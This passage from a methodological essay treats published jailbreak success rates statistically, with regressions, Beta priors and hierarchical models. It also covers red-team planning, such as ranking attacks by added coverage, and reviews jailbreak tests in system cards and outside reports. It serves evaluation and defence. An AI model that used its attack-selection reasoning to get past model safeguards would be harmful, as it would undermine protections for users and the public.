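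Three standard corrections for publication bias, including a selection model, barely improved the agreement. The corrections may have failed, since they have to estimate the amount of selection from the same published studies they are correcting, often only a few dozen. The choice of correction can also change the result. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied several to the same literature and found that the estimated size of the bias depended heavily on the method.

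Another explanation is that the meta-analyses and the replications measured different effects. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues tested this in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (2022). They assumed the worst case for publication bias, excluding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. They could do this for 13 of the topics. The average effect dropped from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but for 62% of them it was still larger than in the replication.

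Publication bias of this kind therefore can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of it, since the worst case more than halved the average effect. The test assumes that publication depends only on whether a result is significant. If researchers also chose the larger of their non-significant results, even the worst-case estimate would be too high.

Lewis and colleagues think small differences in method may explain some of the rest. Two of them had earlier replicated an experiment on how people learn categories and found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. Over four more replications, they removed minor differences between their procedure and the original, and in the last one they found an effect of 0.71. A reader who saw only the first replication would have greatly overestimated how much of the fall was due to the original study.

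Topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses still tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. An inflated literature can therefore rank effects fairly well even when it overstates their size, although 15 topics are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

Some newer methods forecast the replication's result as well as correcting the original estimate. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes one that Pawel and Held published in 2020, which allows for both an inflated original estimate and real differences between the studies. It uses an assumed default for the size of those differences instead of estimating it from the data, so users have to check how much the forecast depends on that default.

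Li and colleagues likewise assume a level of selection, informed by many past meta-analyses, rather than estimating it from a single small literature. If significant results are five times as likely to be published, each non-significant study counts five times. They tested this by forecasting the results of two large replications of infant research before seeing them. In one, on whether babies prefer the way adults talk to infants, the published average effect was 0.67 and the replication found 0.35.

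Correcting for selection improved the forecasts, but it didn't make the 95% prediction intervals fully reliable. In the other project, none of Li and colleagues' models produced intervals that contained 95% of the laboratories' results. The laboratories had followed the same protocol, so the features the team could measure hardly varied, and unmeasured differences probably caused much of the spread in results. They recommend that future projects deliberately vary the important conditions and record them, so that forecasters can learn how much each one matters.

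## Turning a reported rate into a calibrated prior

A prior is a probability distribution for a success rate, set before testing. Priors are calibrated if their ranges contain the measured rate as often as stated, so that 90% ranges contain it 90% of the time. No published method appears to turn a reported jailbreak rate into a calibrated prior. The corrections from genetics are the obvious place to start, but jailbreak papers rarely meet the conditions those corrections require.

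### Conditions that jailbreak papers fail to meet

Shrinkage formulas need a standard error for each estimate, and a reader can calculate one only if the paper reports how many requests it tested. A rate of 94.0% could mean 47 successes out of 50 (a standard error of 3.4 percentage points), 94 out of 100 (2.4 points) or 489 out of 520 (1.0 point).

Conditional likelihood also needs a known reporting threshold. Jailbreak research has none, so the threshold has to be guessed, and the corrected rate can depend heavily on the guess. For example, a published rate of 82% on 50 requests stays at about 82% after correction if the team would have published anything above 60%, but falls to about 71% if it would have published only 80% or more.

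Tweedie's formula and the bootstrap work without a threshold, but they need results for the discarded variants. Maple and colleagues point out that many attack papers report success rates for only a few of the possible settings.

Many of these methods assume normally distributed errors, as van Zwet and colleagues do in their correction for clinical trials. But jailbreak success rates cluster near 100%, where the errors are skewed, and two of the 30 published rates in *Jailbreak Foundry* are exactly 100%. A binomial model of the successes and failures avoids this problem, but it too needs the counts.

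The hardest condition to meet is that both studies measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "attack success rate" means different things in different studies, and even within the same study. Matched reproductions come closest to meeting this condition. They also make the other conditions less important, because someone with enough pairs of published and reproduced rates can directly measure how much rates usually fall.

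### A regression on 30 pairs

Fang and colleagues provide 30 such pairs. Let x be the published rate and y the reproduced rate, both in percent. The average of x is 84.01 and the average of y is 84.27. The squared deviations of x from its average add up to 6,873, and the products of the paired deviations of x and y add up to 5,115. The least-squares line is therefore

slope = 5,115 / 6,873 = 0.744

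intercept = 84.27 − 0.744 × 84.01 ≈ 21.7

**predicted reproduced rate = 21.7 + 0.74 × published rate.**

The reproduced rates scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Dividing that by the square root of 6,873 gives the slope a standard error of 0.09, and so a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.93. The line predicts 96% for an attack published at 100% and 66% for one published at 60%. It predicts a fall for attacks published above 85% and a rise for those published below, which matches the earlier comparison of attacks published above and below 90%.

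Regression to the mean would produce such a pattern even without any publication selection. If noise were the only cause, the expected slope would be

slope from noise alone = 1 − (noise variance / total variance of the published rates).

The total variance is 237. If every paper had tested 50 requests, the noise variance would average about 22, and noise alone would lower the slope to about 0.9. Noise therefore explains less than half of the gap between 0.74 and 1. It may explain even less, because any luck in the choice of requests carried over to the reproductions. But the interval for the slope includes 0.9, so noise could also explain the whole gap.

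A few attacks strongly affect the fitted line. Without DeepInception, the attack with the lowest published rate, the slope is 0.65. SATA-MLM and SATA-ELP, two variants from one paper, had reproduced rates 20.0 and 16.4 points above their published rates. Without those two, the slope is 0.85, close to what noise alone would produce. Three other papers also contributed two variants each, and in each pair the changes from published to reproduced rate differed by no more than two points. The data are therefore closer to 26 independent observations than to 30.

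The extra round of repairs raised the fitted line slightly and reduced the scatter around it. A team that makes no such repairs should expect somewhat lower rates than the line gives, and more scatter.

The scatter is uneven because rates can't exceed 100%. A better program can add 20 points to an attack published at 68%, but at most three to one published at 97%. The typical distance from the line is about 5 points for the 21 attacks published above 80% and about 10 points for the other nine.

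### A prior for a reported 95%

For an attack published at 95%, the line predicts a reproduced rate of 92.4%. Allowing for uncertainty in the line as well as the scatter, the standard deviation of this prediction is 7.5 points. A Beta distribution can represent it, with parameters a and b that satisfy

a + b = mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1 = 0.924 × 0.076 / 0.075² − 1 ≈ 11.

Splitting this total in proportion to the mean gives roughly Beta(11, 1), which has a mean of 92%. Under this prior, the rate has a 10% chance of being below 81% and a 5% chance of being below 76%. One of the 15 attacks with published rates of 90% or more had a reproduced rate below 81%.

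This prior predicts only the success rate another team would measure if it repeated the same test on the same target model with the same judge, so the predicted rate includes the effect of that judge's errors.

The Beta(11, 1) prior fails badly on a new target. On GPT-5.1, the same 30 attacks averaged 29.5%. The prior puts the probability of a success rate below 50% at one in 2,048, yet TAP and AIM, both published at 94%, never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Some other attacks still worked on that model. JAIL-CON-CIT scored 94%, above its published 92%, and AIR scored 78%, below its published 95%.

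New data would also correct this prior slowly. To update a Beta prior, we add the observed successes to a and the observed failures to b. After three successes on ten requests, Beta(11, 1) becomes Beta(14, 8), which still has a mean of 64%.

### Correcting in stages

Readers can get a better prior by adjusting the reported rate to the conditions they care about, such as the judge and attempt budget, before applying shrinkage. Shrinking first would move the estimate towards an average of rates measured with different judges and attempt budgets, which doesn't correspond to any particular setup.

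The first stage corrects for the judge's errors, using error rates measured on the attack's own responses where possible. If the paper's responses are public, people can label a sample of them to measure these rates. Otherwise, the prior has to allow for a range of plausible error rates.

The second stage converts the attempt budget. Suppose the corrected rate is 95% with ten tries per request, and the reader wants the rate for one try. If every request is equally difficult and the tries are independent, the one-try rate is

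1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%.

If 95% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the one-try rate is 95%. Any other mixture of requests gives a rate between 26% and 95%, so a prior that uses only the published figure should cover most of that range. The number of successes on each request would narrow the range considerably. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal can have a one-try rate below 26%.

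The third stage shrinks the estimate to allow for noise and selection. For a test on the original requests, the slope of 0.74 is a reasonable starting point, at least for attacks like those in *Jailbreak Foundry*. For new requests, the prior should also allow for the possibility that the attack was tuned to the original ones, which can't be detected from the 30 pairs. The size of this effect in jailbreak research is unknown, so the prior should treat even its average as uncertain.

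The last stage adds effects for the target and the attack. At this point it is better to fit all the stages together than to pass a single number from one to the next. An uncertain judge correction could turn a reported 95% into anything from 70% to an impossible 105%, and passing on only the midpoint would make later stages greatly understate that uncertainty.

### The hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates many related rates at once, and uses the variation between them to decide how far to shrink each one. For jailbreaks, each record could be one request under one attack, against one target, in one study. If the judge accepts y of m responses, then

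y ~ Binomial(m, q)

q = f + (e − f) × p

**logit(p) = μ + A + T + C + R + S + β × O.**

p is the true chance of success on one try, e is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. The logit, or log-odds, is ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so adding effects never produces a rate above 100%. μ is the average level, and the next five terms are effects for the attack (A), the target (T), their combination (C), the request (R) and the study's procedures (S). O is 1 if the attack's inventors made the measurement and 0 otherwise, and β is the average advantage in their results, including the advantage from selection and tuning.

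Each of the five effects has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and its own variance, which the data help to estimate. These distributions cause the shrinkage, so an attack's estimate can move far from the average attack's only when the attack has many results. For an attack with independent tries, averaging the earlier formula for repeated tries over requests turns these chances into a success rate for any attempt budget.

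The model also needs priors for μ, β and the variances. For example, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) fits a simpler model of this kind to attacks using text and images. It uses a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for the average level and the fixed effects, and an exponential prior with a mean of 1 for the standard deviations of the varying effects. The normal prior implies a 95% probability that the success rate at the average level is between about 2% and 98%.

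Published data can't yet separate all of these terms. If only an attack's inventors have tested it, we can't distinguish their advantage from the attack's strength. If each combination of attack and target appears in only one study, we can't distinguish C from the effect of that study's procedures. Fang and colleagues' grid of 30 attacks on ten targets helps estimate A, T and C because the judge and requests stay the same. Their matched runs put β near zero for tests that reuse the original requests. To estimate the effects of different procedures, several teams would have to test the same attacks on the same targets.

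### How much requests and targets matter

Two studies have fitted parts of this model. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) includes separate effects for prompts and participants. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,812 automated attacks on five open-weight targets to measure how much the attacker's instructions matter. The table shows the variance of each effect on the log-odds scale and how much an increase of one standard deviation in that effect multiplies the odds of success.

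| Study | Effect | Variance | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Prompt | 3.67 | 6.8 times |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Participant | 0.43 | 1.9 times |
| Feffer and colleagues | Target model | 0.074 | 1.31 times |
| Feffer and colleagues | Type of harm | 0.046 | 1.24 times |
| Feffer and colleagues | Instruction template | 0.021 | 1.16 times |

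Success rates vary widely between prompts. If the average prompt succeeds half the time, one a standard deviation easier succeeds 87% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder succeeds 13% of the time. A prior for new prompts has to allow for this variation, especially if the test will be small.

It would be a mistake to use the seemingly small target variance in Feffer and colleagues' study for other targets, because it comes from five models and one attack method, with success rates mostly between 10% and 25%. In Fang and colleagues' grid, average rates ranged from 9.1% to 78.8%. Feffer and colleagues' statistical model also has no term for combinations of factors, although their results suggest one is needed. Naming a specific and severe physical harm in the instructions, instead of the general type, reduced success on the heavily guarded GLM-5.2 from 13.9% to 5.3%, a much larger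 change than the average over all five targets.

Requests also resemble one another, which the single term R ignores. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts with similar meanings and give each group one success probability. For prompt i in group k, with m responses and x successes,

xᵢ ~ Binomial(m, pₖ), pₖ ~ Beta(1, 1).

The overall rate is the unweighted average of the group probabilities, so 20 versions of one question together count no more than a single unusual question. The number of groups is also unknown, and the data determine which values are plausible.

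They tested this on four sets of adversarial prompts with two small language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, and the grouping reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. At a factor of 5.6, 50 requests would carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error for a rate of 80% would rise from 5.7 to 13 percentage points.

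However, their intervals are too narrow for a prior about new requests. On one set, the ordinary 95% interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%, even though the correction assumes fewer independent prompts. The corrected interval describes the average over the groups in the test and doesn't allow for different groups in another test. Adding a second request effect, shared by similar requests, to the hierarchical model would account for this.

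### Predicting the effect of a new target

Without further information about a new target, a hierarchical model treats it as a random draw from the earlier ones. This assumption is poor if newer targets are usually harder to attack. Including a measurable feature of the target could improve the prediction, and the best-studied candidate is its general capability.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attacker was a language model that wrote the jailbreak prompts, using four known methods. They measured the capability of both models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and defined the gap between them as

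δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

For each target, they then fitted a straight line:

logit(ASR) = k × δ + b.

The median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. When attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 31%. It rises to 71% if the attacker scores 80% on the exam and the target 60%, and falls to 8% if those scores are swapped.

A curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family also predicted success fairly well on newer closed models that were not used in the fit. This is encouraging because a prior has to make the same kind of prediction. But the rates count the best of the four methods with up to 25 tries, so they need converting before comparison with a one-try rate. Also, many published attacks are fixed templates with no attacker model, so they have no capability gap.

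A target's capability only partly explains its resistance. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capability scores predicted, perhaps because of heavier safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median. Fang and colleagues' attacks also worked more often on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-OSS-120B, although GPT-5.1 is more capable. The capability gap can be used to set the prior's expected value of T, but the prior should still be wide.

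The estimate of a new attack's effect could also start from the average for its category, since success rates vary by type of attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks and several other categories produced them 12% to 15% of the time.

Such averages can mislead on a particular target. In Fang and colleagues' grid, attacks that disguise the request as code, equations or a structured document succeeded 66.0% of the time on average, the highest rate of any type. They averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Without C, the model would give these attacks the same advantage on every target.

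Even models trained on the same data can differ in which jailbreaks work best on them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares 150 small models from 25 sets of pretraining data, all with the same safety training. Of 91 attack templates, the most successful one stayed the same in 67% of comparisons when the safety training was repeated with its examples in a different order, but in only 27% when the pretraining was repeated with a different random seed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, the lead reversed 2.2% of the time after the safety training was reordered and 25.3% of the time after the pretraining seed was changed. These models have only a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to large ones. Still, the results suggest that T and C should be specific to a particular trained version of a model, not to a product name or a model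 family.

The results on GPT-5.1, where six of the 30 attacks scored 0% and the best scored 94%, show how wide a prior for a new attack needs to be. A normal distribution of log-odds with a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 2.6 roughly reproduces them. With 50 requests per test, this distribution would give an average of 30% and about five scores of zero. Its median is 17%, and its central 80% range runs from about 1% to 85%. That range is too wide to predict any single attack's success rate precisely, but it is much more realistic than Beta(11, 1). A published rate would narrow it only to the extent that success on older targets predicts success on GPT-5.1.

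### Testing calibration

To test a prior, a team has to predict results that it did not use to fit the prior. Leaving out one attack at a time is the simplest method, but it makes the test too easy when the same paper contributed a similar variant. If SATA-ELP stays in the data when SATA-MLM is left out, its 16-point rise makes SATA-MLM's 20-point rise less surprising. The test should therefore leave out whole papers.

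The regression on the 30 pairs does fairly well on this test overall. Leaving out each paper in turn, refitting the line and calculating an 80% range for each omitted attack gives ranges that contain 23 of the 30 reproduced rates, or 77%. But the ranges contain 19 of the 21 rates for attacks published above 80%, and only four of the nine for the others. They are too wide for strong attacks and too narrow for weaker ones because the line assumes equal scatter everywhere. A binomial model on the log-odds scale should handle this better.

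Predictions for new targets need a separate test that leaves out every result for one target at a time. The test should also leave out closely related models, because results for a model that shares most of its training with the target can reveal the target's own results. Fitting the prior to older targets and testing it on newer ones best imitates real use.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* predicts a new target's success rate by combining its results on a few test prompts with the results of similar models. The target's own results received an average weight of 17% after one prompt and 84% after 50, so the information from other models was about as informative as five to ten prompts on the target. The evaluation used 200 random splits, which could put related models from the same provider in both the fitting and test groups. The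 method starts from responses that the team collected itself, so it doesn't correct published rates.

In *HSPR*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for software agents, starting with Beta distributions based on past agents' results and updating them with each new result. After running 10% of the tasks, they could estimate the full score with an average error of 1.7 points. They left out each test agent when fitting the method, but they note that the fitting data could still include other agents built on the same underlying model. Both methods are good evidence that past results can reduce testing, but neither shows what would happen with an unfamiliar family of models.

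Coverage, the share of results inside the stated ranges, can't be the only measure of success, because a range from 0% to 100% always contains the result but is useless. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) tested a correction on 167 online experiments with replications. The 90% intervals contained 92% of the replication results without the correction and 91% with it, even though the correction reduced the average error by a fifth.

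The logarithmic score measures both accuracy and width. For each result left out, it takes

score = ln(probability that the prior gave to the measured number of successes),

and a higher average is better. If TAP's test on GPT-5.1 had 50 requests, Beta(11, 1) gave its zero successes a probability of about one in 400 billion, for a score of −27. A prior that considers every rate equally likely would have given them a probability of one in 51, for a score of −3.9. One confident mistake of this kind can outweigh many slightly better predictions on familiar targets.

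The current data are enough to detect only large calibration errors. For ranges that should contain 80% of results, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 8 points with 26 papers and about 13 points with ten targets, even if each target counts as one independent result. Ranges that contain only 60% of new targets' average rates could therefore easily pass the test.

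## Using corrected rates in red-team planning and robustness reports

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A red team can use rough estimates from other people's papers to decide which attacks to test first, because the tests will correct them. When the team later reports on the model's robustness, it needs to measure it and shouldn't present those estimates as results.

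### Updating a claimed rate on a new target

Suppose a team wants to use an attack on a new model, and the attack's published success rate is 95%. The team starts from Beta(11, 1), the prior for a matched reproduction of such an attack. The attack then succeeds on 6 of 20 trial requests, so the updated distribution is Beta(17, 15), with a mean of 17/32, or 53%. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), would have given Beta(7, 15), with a mean of 7/22, or 32%.

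Beta(11, 1) has the same effect as 12 earlier requests with 11 successes, although nobody had run any requests on this model. The 95% range of the updated distribution is about 36% to 70%, which excludes the 30% the team just measured.

This overconfidence wastes tests. Suppose the attack's true success rate on the new model is 30%, and the team has a second attack that it knows works on about 45% of requests. The team will prefer the first attack until its estimate of that attack's rate falls to 45%. If the first attack succeeds at exactly its true rate, that takes 38 requests.

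A flat prior avoids the problem but ignores the published claim completely. A better choice is a mixture, for example 90% Beta(11, 1) and 10% flat. The data then shift the weight towards whichever component predicted them better:

weight on the flat part = 0.1 × F / (0.1 × F + 0.9 × N),

where F and N are the probabilities that the flat and narrow priors gave to the observed result. For 6 successes in 20, F is 4.8% and N is 0.0095%, so the weight on the flat part rises from 10% to 98%. The mean of the mixture is then 32%, the same as with a flat prior. After only 3 successes in the first ten requests it is already 36%, low enough for the team to switch to the second attack. The mixture also costs almost nothing if the claim holds. After 19 successes in 20, its mean is 94%, the same as with Beta(11, 1) alone.

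The 10% is only an example. Several attacks with high published rates failed completely on GPT-5.1, so for a model like that, the flat part should get much more weight.

Under the Beta(11, 1) prior, the probability of six or fewer successes in 20 was about one in 6,800. A result this surprising suggests that either the prior doesn't suit the target or the team's program is faulty. Running the program on an older model, where the attack is known to work, would help tell these apart.

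### Ranking attacks by what they could add

Ranking attacks by their average expected rate is a poor way to plan, because a team can drop the attacks that fail. Suppose attack A almost certainly works on 40% of requests. Attack B has a one in four chance of working on 90% and otherwise works on 10%, so its average is only 30%. A short trial will show which of the two rates B has. A team that tries both attacks and keeps the better one can therefore expect a rate of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40%, or 52.5%.

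The advantage grows with more attacks of this kind. With five attacks like B whose results are independent, the chance that at least one works on 90% of requests is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, and the expected rate of the best one is 71%. Fang and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5.1 had results just as uneven. But similar attacks often fail together, so five that use the same kind of disguise may offer little more than one.

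The next attack a team tests should also succeed on requests where the earlier ones fail. Suppose attack X works on 60 of 100 requests. Attack Y works on 55, all of them among X's 60. Attack Z works on only 20, but X fails on 15 of those. After X, the team should test Z, which raises the number of requests with a successful attack to 75, while Y would add none.

The same idea applies when a team wants to use attacks to improve a model's defences. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, value each attack by how much safer a model becomes when its defender uses examples of that attack. They write v(S) for the safety score that a set of attacks S produces. An attack's value is its average contribution over all the orders in which a defender could add the n attacks:

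value of attack i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [v(attacks before i, plus i) − v(attacks before i)].

This is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide credit among players. An attack that duplicates others gets a low value because it adds little once they are in the set.

Success rates were a poor guide to usefulness on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Across ten kinds of attack, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.215. Automatically optimised text had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh for usefulness, while role-play ranked second despite never succeeding. However, with only ten kinds of attack, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a figure this low. The usefulness scores were also close together, at 0.904 for first place and 0.846 for seventh.

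The results for sets of attacks are more relevant to planning. On a different small model, Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of choosing two or four attacks. The score gives 80% weight to resisting jailbreaks and 20% to answering harmless requests.

| How the attacks were chosen | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
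| Highest success rates | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Most useful on their own | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Largest gain at each step | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Adding whichever attack brought the largest gain worked best both times. The attacks that were most useful on their own made a poor set, presumably because they overlapped. Choosing by success rate worked badly for two attacks but fairly well for four, so success rates aren't useless.

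The reported scores for the chosen sets are probably a little too high, because the team used those same scores to choose the sets. The method also takes a lot of work. Choosing four attacks out of ten this way means building and testing 34 defended versions of the model, though testing every possible set of four would take 210. Both experiments used a defence that places examples in the model's prompt, so the results may differ for defences that retrain the model.

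### The risk of false comfort

The strongest objection to correcting published rates is that it could make models look safer than they are. Real attackers look for an attack that works, change it when it fails, and keep trying, rather than choosing one at random and accepting its average rate. If a safety team reads that a claimed 95% success rate is really 30%, it may relax when it shouldn't.

The correction applies to a single recipe, meaning one attack with fixed settings and a fixed limit on attempts, so it doesn't estimate what a determined attacker can achieve. Suppose ten recipes each have a claimed success rate of 20%, and correction halves this to 10%. If their successes are independent, the share of requests on which at least one recipe works falls only from 89% to 65%. Souly and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-4o between the best single attack and the best choice of attack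 for each request.

The objection is still right about one common mistake, treating the highest corrected rate as a corrected worst case. In the example of five attacks like B, each attack has an expected rate of 30%, but the highest of the five true rates has an expected value of 71%. Shrinkage pulls estimates together, so they vary less than the true rates do. To estimate the rate of the best available attack, a planner can draw one possible rate for each attack from its distribution, record the highest, and average the recorded values over many repetitions. The draws should be correlated, because a well-defended target lowers many rates at once.

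Corrected rates cover only the attacks on the planner's list. The *Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models blocked nearly all attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Even an accurate corrected rate for a fixed disguise would therefore have given a planner little information about the main danger.

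A report can describe the worst case by estimating how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models, tested under identical conditions, by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost estimate can include the search for a good attack, which the success rate of a finished attack leaves out. The estimate is still an upper bound, because a better attacker might find a cheaper method.

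Published defences have also performed worse under independent testing. Because the incentives in defence papers favour low jailbreak success rates, a low rate in one deserves as much caution as a high rate in an attack paper.

### What recent model reports disclose

AI companies publish safety reports on new models, called system cards. For its GPT-5.2 card (December 2025), OpenAI used an adaptation of StrongREJECT, which inserted known jailbreaks into requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes more informative tests. In one, OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts written by other models and reported the share it refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

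Another test uses attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. Astra passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots the pass rate against n, so readers can look up the rate for the number of attempts they care about.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in the same week. In the main automated test in its *System Card* (2026), an attacker model has up to 400 calls to get help with a hacking task. The attacker is told when the safeguards block it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. After changing the tasks and a grader, Anthropic also reran the test on three older models, which keeps the comparison fair.

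| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biology, violence and hacking | Hacking |
| Production safeguards | Off | On |
| Attempts | Pass rate plotted against number of attempts | Up to 400 calls for the automated attacker |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for the fixed prompts | Eight runs per model |
| Test of success | Whether a response could help with harm | Whether the attacker achieved its goal |

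These differences rule out a direct comparison. OpenAI tested the model without the extra classifiers that protect it in public use, while Anthropic tested the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI's approach helps to judge the training, and Anthropic's is closer to what an attacker would face.

Fixed prompts can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over its predecessors. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did worse on the fixed prompts partly because the attackers had designed those prompts to break earlier models. Even if Astra were no more robust overall, it would probably do better on prompts chosen because they beat its predecessors. Using an unfamiliar attacker for half of the prompts tests whether Astra's training carries over to new attacks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

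The same percentage can describe very different risks, depending on how many attempts it covers. OpenAI reports on its website that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in hacking-related jailbreak tests, which means it did not refuse 8.5%. The Astra card also gives a figure of 8.5%, but for the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that figure would correspond to only 0.6% per attempt, whereas a rate of 8.5% per attempt would give a 74% chance of at least one success in 15.

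The number of jailbreaks found by outside testers depends heavily on the rule for success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic says that one was work its policy permits, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests the policy also permits. Six of these ten produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. The same sessions therefore contain 11 successes, four or none, depending on the rule. Anthropic's count of none is the most favourable to its own model, but the card gives enough detail for readers to apply a different rule.

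A similar disagreement arose over the earlier Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Publishing a rule in advance for what counts as a successful jailbreak would make such disputes easier to settle.

Anthropic's card also reports a test in which the company Gray Swan tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful queries and 100 queries with both harmful and legitimate uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful queries and two of the others. Because the card gives these counts, readers can calculate 95% Wilson intervals, which are about 0.3% to 3.6% for all 200 queries and 0% to 3.7% for the 100 harmful ones. But the card doesn't state how many attempts Gray Swan made at each query, so it is unclear how these rates would change with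 a more persistent attacker.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's classifiers to block anything that didn't look very clearly safe, which meant blocking more harmless requests. Robustness reports should therefore include the share of harmless requests that the same configuration refuses.

Results can become outdated within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared less than eleven weeks after the Astra card. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the newer card reports declines in jailbreak resistance, and OpenAI then changed when the new models refuse high-risk requests.

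An outside test of the same release shows why the configuration matters too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of the model. On one set of dangerous biology requests, an early version without the external classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A single refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been close to 0% or exactly 100%, depending on the version tested. SecureBio avoids this ambiguity by describing the configurations and giving the dates it received them.

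Government testers often measure something other than a success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports that AISI found one for hacking in every round of testing up to launch, sometimes within hours. AISI had unusually extensive access to the system, so this shows that expert attackers could succeed, but not how often an ordinary user would. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models had their safeguards disabled and attacked a simulated company network. AISI states that the results don't apply to the public versions, so they shouldn't be read as jailbreak rates.

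MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, reports a "resilience gap", the difference between a system's safety in normal use and its safety under publicly known attacks. It found that none of 39 models was as safe under attack as in normal use. The gap shows how much attacks reduce safety, but it is a poor way to rank models. A model that responds safely 99% of the time in normal use and 80% under attack has a gap of 19 points. One that drops from 80% to 70% has a gap of only 10 points, yet it is less safe in both conditions.

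MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also anonymizes the systems it graded, so other teams can't check the grades by testing the same systems. Version 1.0 does disclose how often its evaluator wrongly flags safe responses. The descriptions of the jailbreak tests in the two system cards don't include this figure.

### What a reusable report contains

A reusable report lets another team correct the rate, combine it with other results, or convert it to a different setting. None of this requires publishing the attack itself. At minimum, a report should include:

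- The number of successes and the number of requests. Two teams that report 6 out of 20 and 9 out of 30 under the same conditions can combine their results as 15 out of 50, which they couldn't do with percentages alone. Successes for each request are better still, because the forecasts of Feng and colleagues need them. These should include requests that never succeeded. In *Escaping Alignment*, some requests held out even with budgets of about 10,000 tries, and leaving them out made the target look easier to break.

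- The attempt budget and the rule for combining attempts. A call to the model, a turn of conversation and a complete new attack can all count as an "attempt", so the report should define the term. It should also state whether the attacker saw the judge's verdicts or learned when a safeguard had blocked it.

- The definition of success and the judge's error rates. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the response fully satisfies the harmful request, while other evaluations give credit for partial help. The error rates should come from human labels on responses to the same attack and target, and the report should give the number of labels so that readers can allow for uncertainty in the correction.

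- The number of variants tried, including those the team abandoned. Without it, readers can't estimate how much of the best variant's rate is due to luck. The results for all the variants would also show how sensitive the attack is to its settings.

- The result on held-out requests, which the team didn't use to develop the attack or choose its settings. This should appear separately from the result on the development requests, since a combined rate would hide any difference between them. A report on a defence should do the same for attacks that the developers didn't train against.

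- The dates of the tests, the exact version of the model, and the safeguards that were active. If the provider later changes any of these, readers will know that a new rate may describe a different system.
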